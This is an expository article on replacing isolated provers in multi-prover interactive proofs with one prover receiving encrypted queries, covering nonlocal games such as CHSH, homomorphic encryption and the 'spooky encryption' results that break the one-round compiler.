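# Replacing isolated provers with one prover that receives encrypted queries

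## Isolated provers, computational arguments and computing on encrypted data

In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The verifier has little computing power and no reason to trust the prover, but it can choose its questions at random. In a multi-prover interactive proof (MIP), the verifier questions two or more provers who cannot communicate while the protocol runs. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) introduced this model in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* and likened the provers to two suspects who have worked out a joint alibi. The interrogator keeps them in separate rooms and asks each one questions that neither could foresee. Since the late 1990s, cryptographers have tried to obtain the same effect from a single prover by encrypting the questions so that it cannot use one question when answering another.

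### What a second prover adds

Keeping the provers in separate rooms helps the verifier catch false claims. Suppose two provers claim they can colour the three corners of a triangle with two colours so that neighbouring corners always differ. This is impossible, because two of the three corners must share a colour. The verifier names one corner to each prover, and each prover replies with a colour. Half the time the verifier names the same corner to both and expects the same colour; otherwise it names two neighbouring corners and expects different colours. A prover who heard both questions could always pass, because it would know whether the colours should match.

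Separated provers cannot do this. Each of them in effect brings a table with one colour for each corner. If the two tables disagree about some corner, the provers fail when the verifier names that corner to both. If the tables agree everywhere, they describe a single colouring, which must fail on some pair of neighbours. There are six equally likely pairs of questions, so the provers lose on at least one in six. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) treats a ring with any odd number n of corners, where the provers' best winning probability is 1 − 1/(2n). For the triangle that is 5/6, so if the verifier repeats the test 25 times with fresh questions, lying provers pass every round in about one attempt in a hundred. No single answer exposes them, because a colour such as red is valid for any corner. The verifier learns something only by comparing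 two answers, and the comparison is useful only because neither prover knew the other's question.

*Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies* (Kalai, 2018) defines the one-round version. The verifier tosses coins to generate k queries, one for each of k provers. Prover i computes its answer using only the statement and query i, and the verifier then accepts or rejects. If the statement is true, honest provers convince the verifier almost always. Soundness means that if the statement is false, no set of provers, however powerful, can make the verifier accept with more than negligible probability. A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the security parameter, a number that sets the protocol's level of security.

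With one prover, a verifier can check exactly the problems in PSPACE, those that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it runs. This result, written IP = PSPACE, dates from the early 1990s. With several provers, the verifier can check exactly the problems in NEXP, those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, even if the solution is exponentially long. Ben-Or and colleagues had left open whether a second prover adds any power, and Babai, Fortnow and Lund answered in 1991 by proving this second result, MIP = NEXP. Nobody has proved that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, but hardly anyone doubts it.

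Two provers have an equally sharp advantage over one when the verifier only wants to check a long calculation. Suppose the calculation runs for T steps and uses S cells of memory. With one prover, Kalai explains, the verifier's work grows in proportion to S, so a calculation that uses a lot of memory takes nearly as much work to check as to run. The classical protocols also take many rounds and make the prover work far longer than T. With two provers, the verifier needs to send only one query to each. The length of the queries and answers is a fixed power of log T (log T is about 40 for a trillion steps), the verifier's work is the length of the input times a similar factor, and the provers' work is polynomial in T.

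This power is sensitive to what the provers share and what the verifier may ask. *Bounding the Quantum Value of Compiled Nonlocal Games* (Natarajan and Zhang, 2023) collects the known variants. If the verifier must draw the two questions independently, the class falls to AM, a modest extension of NP (the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time). This fits the triangle example, because a verifier can hardly cross-examine the provers if its second question is unrelated to its first. If the provers share quantum entanglement, the class grows to RE, which contains even the halting problem.

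### Proofs, arguments and the price of a single prover

A delegation scheme lets a weak client hand a long computation to a powerful server and check the result in far less time than running the computation would take. Two servers that never communicate would solve the problem, by the 1991 theorem, but a client who rents two servers cannot check whether their owners are communicating. Kalai objects that the assumption of no communication is unrealistic for some uses, such as cryptocurrencies, and either too strong or expensive for cloud computing.

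But with only one server, the client is limited by the theorem IP = PSPACE. A single-prover protocol that is sound against every possible prover can handle only problems in PSPACE, and one with a single round can probably handle far fewer. An argument is a proof system that avoids this limit by being sound only against provers with bounded computing power, usually those that run in polynomial time. False statements may then have convincing "proofs", but finding one must be practically impossible. This guarantee usually rests on a reduction, which converts any successful cheating strategy into an algorithm for a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard, such as factoring large numbers. If the problem turns out to be easy, the guarantee no longer holds.

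A more direct reason why a single prover who receives encrypted questions can only give an argument is that encryption does not stop a prover who can break it. With unlimited time, a prover could try every possible key, read all the questions, and be in the same position as the prover who hears both corners of the triangle.

Ben-Or and colleagues wanted a second prover so that they could avoid complexity assumptions. Cryptographers in 1988 knew few candidates for functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, and in the new model, as Ben-Or and colleagues put it, complexity assumptions were "traded for a physical separation". The attempt to go back to one prover gives up the separation and brings back the assumptions.

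### Encryption that permits computation

For the reverse trade the encryption must do two things: hide each question, and still allow the prover to answer it.

The standard definition of hiding is semantic security. An encryption scheme is semantically secure if, for any two messages of the same length, any efficient algorithm given the public key and an encryption of one of them behaves the same way whichever message was encrypted, up to a negligible difference in probability. An efficient prover can therefore do no more with an encrypted question than with an encryption of zero, which it could have produced itself. Encryption must be randomized to meet this definition, because if each message had only one ciphertext, anyone could encrypt both candidate messages and compare the results with the ciphertext they were given.

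Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a party answer a question it cannot read. In addition to the usual procedures for generating keys, encrypting and decrypting, an FHE scheme has a fourth procedure that takes the public key, a ciphertext of a message m and a description of any function C, and produces a ciphertext of C(m). This procedure does not use the secret key, and the length of its output does not depend on how complicated C is.

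A toy version for a single bit shows how this can work. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so 99 is next to 0, and the secret key is 37. To encrypt a bit m, the key holder picks a random number u and a small error e, and publishes the pair (c, u), where c = 50m + e − 37u. To decrypt, the key holder computes c + 37u, which equals 50m + e, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of 50. This gives 0 if m = 0 and 50 if m = 1. For example, with u = 12 and e = 2, the bit 1 is encrypted as (8, 12). Decryption gives 8 + 444 = 452, which is 52 modulo 100 and rounds to 50, so the bit is 1.

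Someone without the key can add 50 to the first number of the pair. The new pair (58, 12) decrypts to 502, which reduces to 2 and so gives 0. That person has applied NOT to the bit without learning its value. Adding two pairs gives the XOR of their bits (1 if they differ, 0 if they agree). For example, the pair (52, 85) encrypts 0 with error −3. Adding it to (8, 12) gives (60, 97), which decrypts to 49 and so to 1, the XOR of 1 and 0. The errors also add up, and once their total passes 25 the rounding gives the wrong bit. Multiplying encrypted bits is more complicated and makes the errors grow much faster. In 2009 Gentry found the first way to keep them under control through an arbitrary computation.

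Anyone could find the toy scheme's key by trying all hundred candidates. In the schemes that cryptographers use, the key is a long list of numbers. *Spooky Encryption and its Applications* (Dodis, Halevi and colleagues, 2016) describes decryption in these schemes as taking an inner product (multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results) modulo some q, then rounding to the nearest multiple of q/2. The difficulty of the learning with errors (LWE) problem protects the key. In this problem, someone receives many random lists of numbers and, for each list, its inner product with one fixed secret list, plus a small error, and must find the secret list. Without the errors, this would be a system of linear equations that anyone could solve by elimination, but with them no efficient algorithm is known, even for a quantum computer. Cryptographers usually make the slightly stronger assumption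 that no efficient algorithm can distinguish these noisy products from random numbers. Semantic security then follows easily, because a number that looks random still looks random after q/2 is added to it.

Private information retrieval (PIR), an older and weaker tool than homomorphic encryption, lets a client fetch one entry of a database with little communication and without revealing which entry. Homomorphic encryption implies PIR, because the client can encrypt the index and the server can evaluate the lookup on the ciphertext. PIR is often enough here. When the queries of an MIP are only about log T bits long, the number of possible queries is polynomial in T, so a prover can write out its answers to all of them as a table, and the verifier can use PIR to fetch the one it needs.

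### Three kinds of strategy and the CHSH game

Encryption can hide a query while still letting the prover answer it, but this does not guarantee that the prover will answer as an isolated prover would. Cryptographers borrowed terms from quantum physics to describe what else it might do.

A nonlocal game is a one-round game in which a referee draws a pair of questions from a known distribution and sends one to each of two players, Alice and Bob. The players may agree on a plan beforehand but cannot communicate after the referee sends the questions. A fixed rule determines from the questions and answers whether they both win or both lose. The triangle test is a nonlocal game. The value of the game for a given class of strategies is the highest winning probability that class can reach.

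Physicists' standard example is the CHSH game, named after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. Alice and Bob receive independent random bits x and y as questions and answer with bits a and b, respectively. They win if a XOR b = x AND y, which means their answers must differ when both questions are 1 and match otherwise.

A local strategy is one in which each player's answer depends only on that player's own question and on randomness that the two shared beforehand. The local value of CHSH is 3/4. To reach it, both players always answer 0 and lose only when x = y = 1. To see that they cannot do better, suppose first that they use no randomness, and write a₀ and a₁ for Alice's answers to the questions 0 and 1, and b₀ and b₁ for Bob's. Winning every time would require

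a₀ XOR b₀ = 0, a₀ XOR b₁ = 0, a₁ XOR b₀ = 0, a₁ XOR b₁ = 1.

When all four equations are XORed together, the left side is 0 because each answer occurs twice, but the right side is 1. At least one equation must therefore fail, so every such plan fails on at least one of the four question pairs. Shared randomness only lets the provers choose randomly among these plans, so it cannot do better than the best of them.

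In a quantum strategy, the players also share an entangled pair of particles, and each player measures one particle in a way that depends on the question. In the strategy Cleve and colleagues give, Alice measures at angle 0 if x = 0 and at π/4 if x = 1, while Bob measures at π/8 if y = 0 and at −π/8 if y = 1. Their answers agree with probability equal to the squared cosine of the difference between their angles. For the three question pairs that call for equal answers, the difference is π/8, so the players agree with probability cos²(π/8). For the pair that calls for different answers, the difference is 3π/8, so they disagree with probability 1 − cos²(3π/8) = cos²(π/8). The players therefore win with probability cos²(π/8) ≈ 0.854 whatever the questions are, and a theorem of Tsirelson implies that no quantum strategy does better. Entanglement also raises the liars' chances with the triangle,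 from 5/6 to cos²(π/12) ≈ 0.933.

The widest of the three classes, the no-signalling strategies, only forbids the players to communicate. A strategy is no-signalling if the distribution of Alice's answer does not depend on Bob's question, and vice versa. With more than two players, the distribution of any group's joint answers must not depend on the questions put to the other players. When encryption separates the players, Kalai also needs a computational version, in which the distributions may differ as long as no efficient algorithm can tell them apart.

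Within this class, the players can win CHSH every time. *Information causality* (Pawłowski and Scarani, 2011) defines the strategy by giving each winning pair of answers probability 1/2 and each losing pair probability 0.

| x | y | Winning condition | Answers (a, b), each pair with probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a = b | (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
| 0 | 1 | a = b | (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | a = b | (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
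| 1 | 1 | a ≠ b | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |

In every row, Alice's answer is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, so she learns nothing about y. Likewise, Bob learns nothing about x. Their answers still win in every row, so the no-signalling value of CHSH is 1. The strategy cannot be local, because local strategies win with probability at most 3/4.

Rohrlich and Popescu (1995), in *Nonlocality as an axiom for quantum theory*, came to correlations of this kind from physics. They asked whether the impossibility of sending messages faster than light explains why quantum correlations are no stronger than they are, and found that it does not. Their measure was a sum of four correlations, which cannot exceed 2 for local theories or 2√2 for quantum mechanics but can reach 4 without any signal passing. (Half plus an eighth of the sum gives the winning probability in the game, so these are the same three values.)

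Every local strategy is also a quantum strategy, and every quantum strategy is no-signalling, so a game's local value is at most its quantum value, which is at most its no-signalling value. For some games the three values are equal. *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) presents CHSH as a game for which all three differ, which makes it a good test of how well something separates two players.

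### The question

Anyone who sees both questions, x and y, can win CHSH every time by tossing a coin for a and setting b = a XOR (x AND y). They can also convince the triangle verifier every time by tossing a coin for the first colour, then repeating it if the two corners are the same and switching if they differ. Players in separate rooms cannot use these strategies, because neither sees both questions.

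A single prover who receives x and y encrypted under two separate keys falls between these cases, because it holds both questions but can read neither. Dodis and colleagues describe encryption as playing the role that distance plays for Alice and Bob. Homomorphic encryption lets the prover carry out any local strategy, since it can compute on each ciphertext separately. In CHSH, a player without randomness has only four possible strategies (answer 0, answer 1, copy the question, or invert it), and even the toy scheme can handle all of them. Semantic security prevents the prover from signalling, since an answer that depended on the other question would reveal information about that question's ciphertext. Neither property rules out a strategy that is no-signalling but not local.

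In the CHSH game, we can measure how well encryption replaces isolation between the provers by how often an efficient classical prover can win. If encryption is as good as isolation, the prover's maximum winning probability is at most negligibly above 3/4. But if encryption only prevents signalling, nothing said so far rules out the prover winning every time.

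## The first proposal to send one prover every query under a separate key

Kalai credits Biehl, Meyer and Wetzel with the idea of encrypting each query under its own key, which they proposed in 1998 for mobile agents. A mobile agent is a program that its owner sends to run on other people's computers, for example to compare prices in several online shops. Most security research on agents had tried to protect the host computer from a malicious agent, but these three were concerned with hosts that tamper with the agent's computation. They proposed that the agent return each result with a very short proof of correctness, which the owner could check afterwards. A proof with one message in each direction suits this setting because the encrypted queries can leave with the agent and the answers can come back with it.

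Two years later, Aiello, Bhatt and colleagues (2000) claimed a result for all of NP in *Fast verification of any remote procedure call*. In a remote procedure call, one computer asks another to run a program and send back the output. They claimed that, under a computational assumption, the second computer could prove its output correct with no extra messages and polylogarithmic communication, meaning that the number of bits grows only as a fixed power of a logarithm. They also claimed that the proof was witness-indistinguishable, so if a statement has several valid proofs, the verifier cannot tell which one the prover used.

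### Binding the prover or hiding the question

Aiello and colleagues started from a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), a proof that a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen positions. Writing down each prover's answer to every possible query turns any one-round multi-prover proof into a PCP. By the PCP theorem, which dates from the early 1990s, any proof of length T can be rewritten as a PCP of length polynomial in T that the verifier can check by reading only three bits. Reading three bits exposes a false statement with some constant probability, and repeating the check lowers the chance of a mistake.

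The whole PCP is too long for the verifier to receive, since it is at least as long as the computation the verifier wants to avoid. But if the verifier tells the prover which three positions it wants, the prover can make up three bits that pass the check. Kilian had dealt with this in 1992 by making the prover commit to the proof first. In his protocol, the verifier begins by sending a collision-resistant hash function, which turns long inputs into short outputs and for which nobody can feasibly find a collision, meaning two inputs with the same output. The prover hashes the entries of the PCP in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single value remains, the root of a Merkle tree. The verifier names its positions only after the prover has sent the root. The prover then reveals those entries along with the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, and the verifier recomputes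 the root and checks that it matches. For a PCP with a trillion entries, this takes about 40 hashes per position. To change an entry after learning the positions, the prover would have to find a collision.

Kilian's verifier can name its positions openly, but the protocol needs four messages. In 1994 Micali removed the interaction by letting a hash function choose the positions. His security proof treats the hash function as a random oracle, an idealized random function that everyone can query but whose inner workings nobody can exploit. Kalai points out that some schemes are secure in this idealized model but insecure with any real hash function.

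Aiello and colleagues instead hid the positions from the prover by having the verifier fetch each entry with a separate PIR query. The verifier can therefore send all its queries in one message and receive all the answers in the next. Single-server PIR was still new. Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky had shown in 1997 that it was possible, and Cachin, Micali and Stadler had reduced the communication to polylogarithmic length in 1999. The prover must process every entry of its table for each query, because if it could skip an entry, it would know that the verifier had not asked for that one. A prover that has already written out the whole PCP can do this much work.

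### A colouring test on four vertices

A small example shows what hidden positions achieve and what they leave open. It has four points, called vertices, and a line, called an edge, between every two of them, making six edges. A prover claims that it can colour the vertices red, green and blue so that the two ends of every edge differ. The claim is false because two of the four vertices must share one of the three colours, and an edge joins every two vertices.

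A written proof of the claim would be a table with one colour for each vertex. The verifier could pick a random edge and read the colours at its two ends. Any single table fails on at least one of the six edges, so the verifier would catch the lie with probability at least 1/6.

However, the prover can answer two separate PIR queries from different tables. It can answer the first from a table in which every vertex is red and the second from a table in which every vertex is blue. The verifier then sees two different colours every time, even though the prover has learned nothing about the queries. The protocol of 2000 had a gap of this general kind. *Spooky Interaction and its Discontents* (Dwork, Naor and Rothblum, 2016) mentions an oversight about the consistency of the answers, which a probabilistic check can correct. Kilian's protocol does not need such a check, because the root of the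 Merkle tree fixes one table before the verifier asks anything.

In the colouring example, the verifier can check consistency by sometimes asking about the same vertex twice. This turns the test into a two-prover proof like the triangle test:

- With probability 1/2, the verifier sends one random vertex to both provers and accepts if they name the same colour.
- With probability 1/2, it picks a random edge, sends one end to each prover and accepts if they name different colours.

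To find the local value, we need only consider provers who each have a fixed table, as in the triangle test. If the tables disagree about a vertex, the provers lose whenever the verifier sends that vertex to both, which happens with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. If the tables agree everywhere, they describe one colouring, which fails on at least one edge. The verifier picks that edge with probability 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. The provers therefore lose with probability at least 1/12, and they achieve exactly 1/12 by agreeing on a colouring in which only two vertices share a colour. The local value is 11/12, so isolated provers can pass 53 repetitions of the test with fresh questions with probability just under one in a hundred.

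### The compiler step by step

The one-round compiler turns any one-round MIP into a protocol with a single prover. Biehl, Meyer and Wetzel described it with PIR, since nobody had yet constructed fully homomorphic encryption (FHE). Kalai describes it with FHE, which makes the steps easier to state. For an MIP with k provers and a statement x, the steps are as follows.

1. The verifier draws the queries q₁, …, qₖ exactly as the MIP verifier would, and keeps whatever private information the final check will need.
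2. It generates k independent pairs of keys, each with a public and a secret key.
3. It encrypts each query qᵢ under the i-th public key and sends all the ciphertexts and public keys to the prover.
4. For each i, the prover takes the program that the i-th MIP prover would run on x and evaluates it homomorphically on the i-th ciphertext. This gives an encryption of the answer aᵢ under the i-th key. The prover sends back all k encrypted answers.
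5. The verifier decrypts each answer with the matching secret key and accepts if the MIP verifier would accept these answers to these queries.

We can show how an honest prover works by removing one edge from the four-vertex graph, which makes the claim true. If the vertices are labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11 and the edge between 10 and 11 is removed, those two vertices can both be blue, while 00 is red and 01 is green. With red encoded as 00, green as 01 and blue as 10, the prover can compute the colour of a vertex with bits s and t by a short formula: the first bit of the colour is s, and the second is (NOT s) AND t.

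Suppose the verifier draws the edge between 01 and 10. It encrypts the bits 0 and 1 under the first key, and the bits 1 and 0 under the second. The prover applies the formula to each pair of encrypted bits separately and returns two encrypted bits for each vertex. The verifier decrypts the first answer with the first secret key and gets 01, which means green. It decrypts the second answer with the second secret key and gets 10, which means blue. The colours differ, so the verifier accepts. The prover has answered for both MIP provers without learning which vertices the verifier chose, or even whether they were the same vertex.

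Putting the missing edge back makes the claim false again, but the prover can still run the same formula. It now fails only when the verifier draws the edge between 10 and 11, whose ends are both blue. This happens with probability 1/12, so the prover does exactly as well as the best isolated provers. The compiler is sound for this test if no efficient prover can do noticeably better.

The keys must be independent. If the verifier encrypted both vertices under one key, the prover could compute a function of both. It could return an encryption of red as its first answer, then homomorphically compute "red if the vertices are equal, blue otherwise" as its second. It would pass every time without decrypting either vertex. With separate keys, the evaluation procedure of an ordinary FHE scheme cannot combine the two ciphertexts.

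### Completeness and short messages

Completeness, the property that an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true statement, follows from how homomorphic encryption works. Decrypting the i-th answer gives what the i-th MIP prover would have replied to qᵢ, except with negligible probability. The final check therefore receives the same queries and answers as in the original MIP and accepts true statements equally often.

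The MIP's queries and answers are short, and encryption multiplies their length only by a factor polynomial in the security parameter, even when the prover evaluates a program that runs for more than T steps. Total communication is therefore polynomial in the security parameter and log T. The verifier does the MIP verifier's work and also encrypts the queries and decrypts the answers. The prover's work is polynomial in T and the security parameter.

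PIR gives similar savings when the queries are short enough for the prover to tabulate its answers. In the colouring test, each table would have four entries.

Kalai also requires that the MIP verifier's queries not depend on the statement. A client can then send its encrypted queries before deciding which computation to delegate, and the server can attach the encrypted answers to the result. The proof therefore adds no interaction to a remote procedure call. But only the client can check the proof, since nobody else has the secret keys that decrypt the answers.

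### The argument for soundness and the missing step

To argue for soundness, one might try to turn a dishonest prover that often wins the compiled colouring test into two isolated provers, Alice and Bob, who win the original test equally often. If this worked, the dishonest prover's winning probability would be at most 11/12 plus a negligible amount.

Alice receives the first vertex unencrypted. She generates two pairs of keys, encrypts her vertex under the first key, and encrypts 00 under the second in place of Bob's vertex, which she does not need to know. She then runs the dishonest prover on the two ciphertexts, decrypts its first answer and gives that as her own. Bob does the same, except that he encrypts 00 under the first key and his own vertex under the second, and gives the second answer.

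Semantic security guarantees that the substitution does not noticeably change the distribution of Alice's answer from that of the single prover's first answer. Suppose the first answer was red 60 per cent of the time when the second ciphertext contained 11 but only 40 per cent of the time when it contained 00. Then anyone given a ciphertext under the second key could learn something about its contents. They would generate the first key pair themselves, encrypt a vertex under it, run the prover on both ciphertexts and decrypt the first answer with their own secret key. A red answer would be evidence for 11, which semantic security rules out. The same reasoning applies to Bob's answers.

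Semantic security does not justify the conclusion that Alice and Bob together win as often as the single prover. The argument shows that each answer has the right distribution on its own, but the verifier compares two answers, and Alice and Bob take theirs from different runs of the prover. Even if they agree on all the random choices beforehand, the prover receives different ciphertexts in the two runs. In the compiled protocol, both answers come from one run on both real queries, so they may be correlated in a way that the separate runs do not reproduce.

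Semantic security does not help here, because nobody can observe the loss of this correlation without both secret keys. Suppose the prover's two colours fit together when both ciphertexts contain the real vertices, but not when 00 replaces the second vertex. An attacker could use this difference against the second ciphertext only by comparing the two colours. But the second answer is encrypted under the second key, and an attacker who had that secret key could already decrypt the query. The difference can therefore be large even if the encryption is secure.

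In the colouring test, the answers could be correlated in the same way as in the triangle test. The first answer would be a random colour, and the second would be the same colour if the two vertices are equal and otherwise one of the other two colours, chosen at random. Neither answer alone would reveal anything about the other query, yet the pair would always pass. With some encryption schemes, an efficient prover can produce such pairs from the ciphertexts.

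Dwork and colleagues recount that an earlier group, Dwork, Langberg, Naor, Nissim and Reingold, soon found problems in the proof by Aiello and colleagues, and counterexamples to several techniques for proving such a result. Aiello and colleagues reportedly withdrew the paper before the conference opened on 9 July 2000, but too late to keep it out of the printed proceedings (pages 463 to 474). The bibliographic record of the proceedings does not mention a withdrawal. *Rafail Ostrovsky Publications* lists three other papers for 2000 but omits this one, which is consistent with a withdrawal but does not confirm it.

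The counterexamples ruled out certain ways of proving the protocol sound but did not directly refute the protocol, as Dwork and colleagues note. The compiler remained what Kalai calls a heuristic, a method that cryptographers believed to be sound without having a proof.

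## How one prover can coordinate answers to questions it cannot read

Dwork, Langberg, Naor, Nissim and Reingold, who found the gap in the proof by Aiello and colleagues, wrote up their results as *Succinct Proofs for NP and Spooky Interactions* but never published them. Naor lists the manuscript without a date in *All On-Line Papers*, and later authors date it to 2001 or 2004. According to Dodis and colleagues, the manuscript showed that semantic security rules out signalling and that homomorphic encryption permits every local strategy. It left open whether a secure scheme could also let a prover use a strategy that is neither signalling nor local. Such strategies are called spooky, after Einstein's phrase "spooky action at a distance" for quantum entanglement.

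The manuscript did not break the compiler itself, so it was still possible that no real encryption scheme permits spooky strategies and that someone would find a better proof. In 2016, Dodis and colleagues ruled this out by constructing schemes that do permit them. Their main construction assumes only that learning with errors (LWE) is hard, the same assumption behind most homomorphic encryption.

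Their definition measures how far a strategy is from being local. A no-signalling strategy is ε-spooky if, for every local strategy, there is some choice of questions on which the two strategies' answer distributions are at least ε apart. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Their main example, which wins CHSH every time, takes two bits x₁ and x₂ and returns random bits y₁ and y₂ with y₁ XOR y₂ = x₁ AND x₂.

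Dodis and colleagues give ε = 1/2 for this example because the local players in their definition toss separate coins. If the players share randomness, they can use it to choose among four plans that each fail on a different pair of questions, and so win with probability 3/4 whatever the questions are. The distance then falls to 1/4, which a verifier can still easily detect.

### Cutting a ciphertext in two

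The attack uses multi-key homomorphic encryption, which López-Alt, Tromer and Vaikuntanathan introduced in 2012. Unlike an ordinary scheme, a multi-key scheme can combine ciphertexts under different keys into a single ciphertext, which nobody can decrypt without all the keys. Several people can then have a server compute on their pooled data without revealing their individual data. Clear and McGoldrick built such a scheme from LWE in 2015, and Mukherjee and Wichs simplified it soon afterwards.

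As in other LWE schemes, keys and ciphertexts are lists of numbers, and the key holder decrypts by rounding their inner product to 0 or q/2. Before combining ciphertexts under two keys s₁ and s₂, the evaluation procedure stretches each of them to twice its length, so that it matches the two secret keys written one after the other. The final ciphertext is also a list of double length, with one half c₁′ for the first key and the other half c₂′ for the second. For any function f of the two encrypted inputs, the halves satisfy

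⟨s₁, c₁′⟩ + ⟨s₂, c₂′⟩ = (q/2)·f(x₁, x₂) + e (modulo q),

where the angle brackets stand for inner products and e is a small error. Someone who has both keys computes the two inner products, adds them and rounds the sum.

Dodis and colleagues noticed that, with two keys, one can also round the inner products before adding them. Rounding each one separately gives bits y₁ and y₂, and y₁ XOR y₂ is almost always f(x₁, x₂). The prover can therefore split the long ciphertext in half and return each half as an ordinary ciphertext under its own key. A verifier who decrypts the halves separately, as the compiler requires, obtains y₁ and y₂.

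The toy scheme modulo 100 cannot do the evaluation because it cannot multiply encrypted bits, but it can illustrate the last step. Let the first secret key be 37, as before, and the second 61. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = 1 and the two halves are the pairs (76, 12) and (28, 5). The first half gives 76 + 37 × 12 = 520 and the second gives 28 + 61 × 5 = 333, which are 20 and 33 modulo 100. Their sum is 53, which rounds to 50 and gives the bit 1. If we round the numbers separately, 20 gives the bit 0 and 33 gives the bit 1, and their XOR is also 1.

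To see why this works in general, suppose first that there is no error, so v₁ and v₂ add up to exactly 50 or exactly 0. If they add up to 50, v₂ is as far from 50 as v₁ is from 0. When one rounds to 0, the other therefore rounds to 50, and the two bits differ. If they add up to 0, they are equally far from 0 on opposite sides, and the bits agree. The only exceptions are numbers exactly halfway between 0 and 50, such as 25.

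An error changes the result only when a number falls close to one of these halfway points. If the sum is 53 and v₁ is 26, then v₂ is 27. Both round to 50, so the XOR is 0 instead of 1. If ties round to 50, the XOR is wrong for six of the hundred possible values of v₁. In general, the probability of a wrong result is about 2|e|/q, and Dodis and colleagues prove an upper bound of 2(|e| + 1)/q. If q is a billion times larger than the error, the method fails about twice in a billion attempts.

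These figures assume that v₁ is equally likely to take any value, which the evaluation procedure does not guarantee. Dodis and colleagues therefore have the prover draw a random number δ and attach δ to the first half and −δ to the second. They change decryption so that it adds the attached number before rounding. The two shifts cancel in the sum, so the XOR is still right. The shifts also make each answer, taken alone, a uniformly random bit whatever the questions are, so it reveals nothing about either question and the attack does not conflict with semantic security.

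The attack's failure probability depends on how strong an LWE assumption we make. LWE becomes easier as the errors shrink relative to q, and known algorithms solve it when the ratio is exponentially small. If LWE is hard for a ratio of one over some polynomial in the security parameter, the failure probability is also one over a polynomial. For a negligible failure probability, LWE must remain hard when the ratio shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. Cryptographers commonly make this stronger assumption. To beat isolated players at CHSH, a prover only needs a failure probability below 1/4.

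### More than two keys

Rounding first does not work with three keys. Modulo 100, the numbers 20, 20 and 10 add up to 50, but each rounds to 0. Many multi-prover proofs use more than two provers, so Dodis and colleagues found another way to coordinate n answers. Their method follows a 1987 protocol by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in which several parties compute together on secret inputs.

The prover writes f as a circuit of XOR and AND gates. For every wire, it keeps n encrypted bits, one under each key, whose XOR is the value on the wire. For an XOR gate, it adds the two bits under each key, which ordinary homomorphic encryption allows. For an AND gate, it must multiply u₁ XOR … XOR uₙ by v₁ XOR … XOR vₙ. This product is the XOR of the n² smaller products uᵢ AND vⱼ, each of which involves at most two keys. The two-key method splits each small product into one bit under key i and one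 under key j. The prover then adds all the bits under each key to get n encrypted bits for the output wire.

With three keys, each AND gate takes nine small products, any of which can go wrong, so the errors must be small enough for all the gates to succeed together. The method also applies the two-key step repeatedly to its own results, but Clear and McGoldrick's scheme combines only fresh ciphertexts across keys. Dodis and colleagues solve this problem with a chain of key pairs, in which the public key includes an encryption of each secret key under the next pair's public key.

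### Keys with nothing in common

All keys in the LWE construction depend on one public random matrix. In the compiler, a single verifier generates every key, so it could easily use one matrix for all of them or draw a new one for each. If it drew a new matrix for each key, the multi-key evaluation would no longer apply. A defender of the compiler might therefore argue that the attack works only because the keys are not fully independent.

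Dodis and colleagues answer this with a second scheme whose keys have nothing in common. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size was rewritten. They use a version for programs that make random choices. In the simplest form of their scheme, the first public key includes an obfuscated program that contains the first secret key. The program takes encryptions of x₁ and x₂ and works in three steps.

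1. It decrypts x₁ with the secret key inside it.
2. It tosses a coin for y₁ and encrypts the result under the first key.
3. It computes an encryption of y₂ = (x₁ AND x₂) XOR y₁ from the encryption of x₂, without decrypting it.

The last step is easy because, once x₁ and y₁ are fixed, y₂ is one of the four possible functions of the single bit x₂. If x₁ = 0, then y₂ is the constant y₁. If x₁ = 1, then y₂ is x₂ when y₁ = 0 and NOT x₂ when y₁ = 1. The program thus uses the first question to compute the second answer, but the prover running it learns neither question.

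Anyone could generate a second key pair, run the program and decrypt y₂. This reveals nothing about x₁ as long as y₁ remains hidden, because y₁ is random and masks x₁. The scheme also needs an encryption method that prevents the ciphertext of y₂ from showing which of the four functions produced it, even if somebody runs the program on malformed keys. Dodis and colleagues then prove that nobody can efficiently distinguish the public key from one whose program contains no secret key.

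This scheme makes no errors, and for short questions it supports every no-signalling strategy for two players. It needs much stronger assumptions than LWE. It is also more artificial, since a verifier would have to publish the program that lets the prover cheat. Still, it shows that independent keys and semantic security are not enough in general to keep a prover's answers separate.

### Winning CHSH

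To win CHSH with the LWE scheme, the prover lets f be AND. The verifier sends x encrypted under the first key and y encrypted under the second. The prover runs the multi-key evaluation of AND, attaches the random shifts and returns the two halves. The verifier decrypts them to bits a and b, which satisfy a XOR b = x AND y unless a rounding error occurs, which has small probability.

An efficient classical prover therefore wins the CHSH game almost always, while isolated classical players can win with probability at most 3/4. For CHSH, this encryption protects the verifier only by preventing signalling.

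The prover needs the multi-key evaluation only because x AND y cannot be written as the XOR of one bit that depends only on x and another that depends only on y. For the same reason, no local strategy wins every time. If the rule were a XOR b = x XOR y, the prover could always win by returning both ciphertexts unchanged, and isolated players could always win by repeating their questions as answers.

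### Colouring any graph with two colours

CHSH involves no claim to prove, so to show that the compiler can accept false statements, Dodis and colleagues attacked a two-prover test for 3-colouring. The test had been suggested by Dwork, Langberg and their co-authors, who had found the version with a written proof (a PCP) unsound and asked whether two provers would repair it.

The test relies on a theorem that Petrank proved in 1994. For some constant ε > 0, it is NP-complete to distinguish graphs that can be 3-coloured from graphs in which every assignment of three colours gives the same colour to both ends of at least a fraction ε of the edges. A test that detects errors of this size is therefore enough for every problem in NP. The verifier picks a random edge with ends u and v. With probability 1/3 each, it sends u to one prover and v to the other, sends u to both, or sends v to both. It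 accepts if the provers return the same colour when sent the same vertex and different colours when sent different vertices.

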